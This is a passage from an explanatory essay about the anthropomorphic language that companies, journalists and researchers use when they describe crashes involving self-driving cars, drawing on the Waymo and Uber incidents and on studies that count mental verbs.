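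Companies now choose their verbs carefully. In January 2026, a robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, hit a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that its technology had "immediately detected" the child and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. "Detected" is a mechanistic word, and much better than "saw". But the statement covers only what happened after the child appeared. A careful person driving past a school at drop-off time might have slowed down before then. American regulators opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised appropriate caution. "Caution" is a mental word, but it covers the car's speed before the emergency, which Waymo's more technical statement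 had left out.

Companies also often say that their cars "yielded", which means that the car gave way because somebody else had priority. A car that stopped because an unidentified object was in its lane, as Cruise's did, would look the same to a bystander.

### Counting the words

All of these accidents became famous, so they aren't a representative sample. Uber's records from September 2016 to March 2018 list 37 other crashes and incidents in which its test cars were driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, and 25 of those were rear-end collisions. Very few people have read a headline about what the car "decided" in any of them. The examples of wording above are also among the most striking, so they don't show how often journalists write this way.

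Estimating that would require a count across many articles. Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and colleagues did this for AI in general by searching a very large collection of news stories for mental verbs with "AI" or "ChatGPT" as the subject. The verbs were less common than one might expect. "Needs" was the most frequent with "AI", and it often meant only that something was necessary, as in "AI needs a lot of data". Counting verbs alone would therefore exaggerate how often journalists attribute mental states to machines.

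Myra Cheng and colleagues (2024) developed a measure, AnthroScore, that takes context into account. It removes the name of a technology from a sentence and uses a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". A human pronoun fits "___ chose to ignore her" better than "___ needs new tyres", for example. They found that news headlines described technology in more human terms than the research papers behind the stories did. This is consistent with the difference between the headlines about Tempe and the investigators' report, but the study covered computing research rather than accidents.

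Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for accidents involving robots or self-driving cars. Such a count would need ordinary crashes for comparison. Kelcie Ralph and colleagues (2019) analysed 200 American news reports of crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, and found that journalists often wrote about what a vehicle did even though a person was driving it. Because "the car hit her" is normal English for a crash, only words such as "chose" and "thought" would show that journalists write differently about self-driving cars.

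Even a perfect count couldn't show that the wording did harm. The headlines about Tempe came after the crash, so they can't have helped cause it, and finding out whether they changed whom readers blamed would take experiments like Fausey and Boroditsky's. Wording could contribute to an accident only by influencing someone beforehand, such as a safety driver who had heard that the car looks out for pedestrians. The investigators attributed Vasquez's inattention to complacency, which 73 uneventful trips could have produced even in someone who thought of the car purely as a machine.
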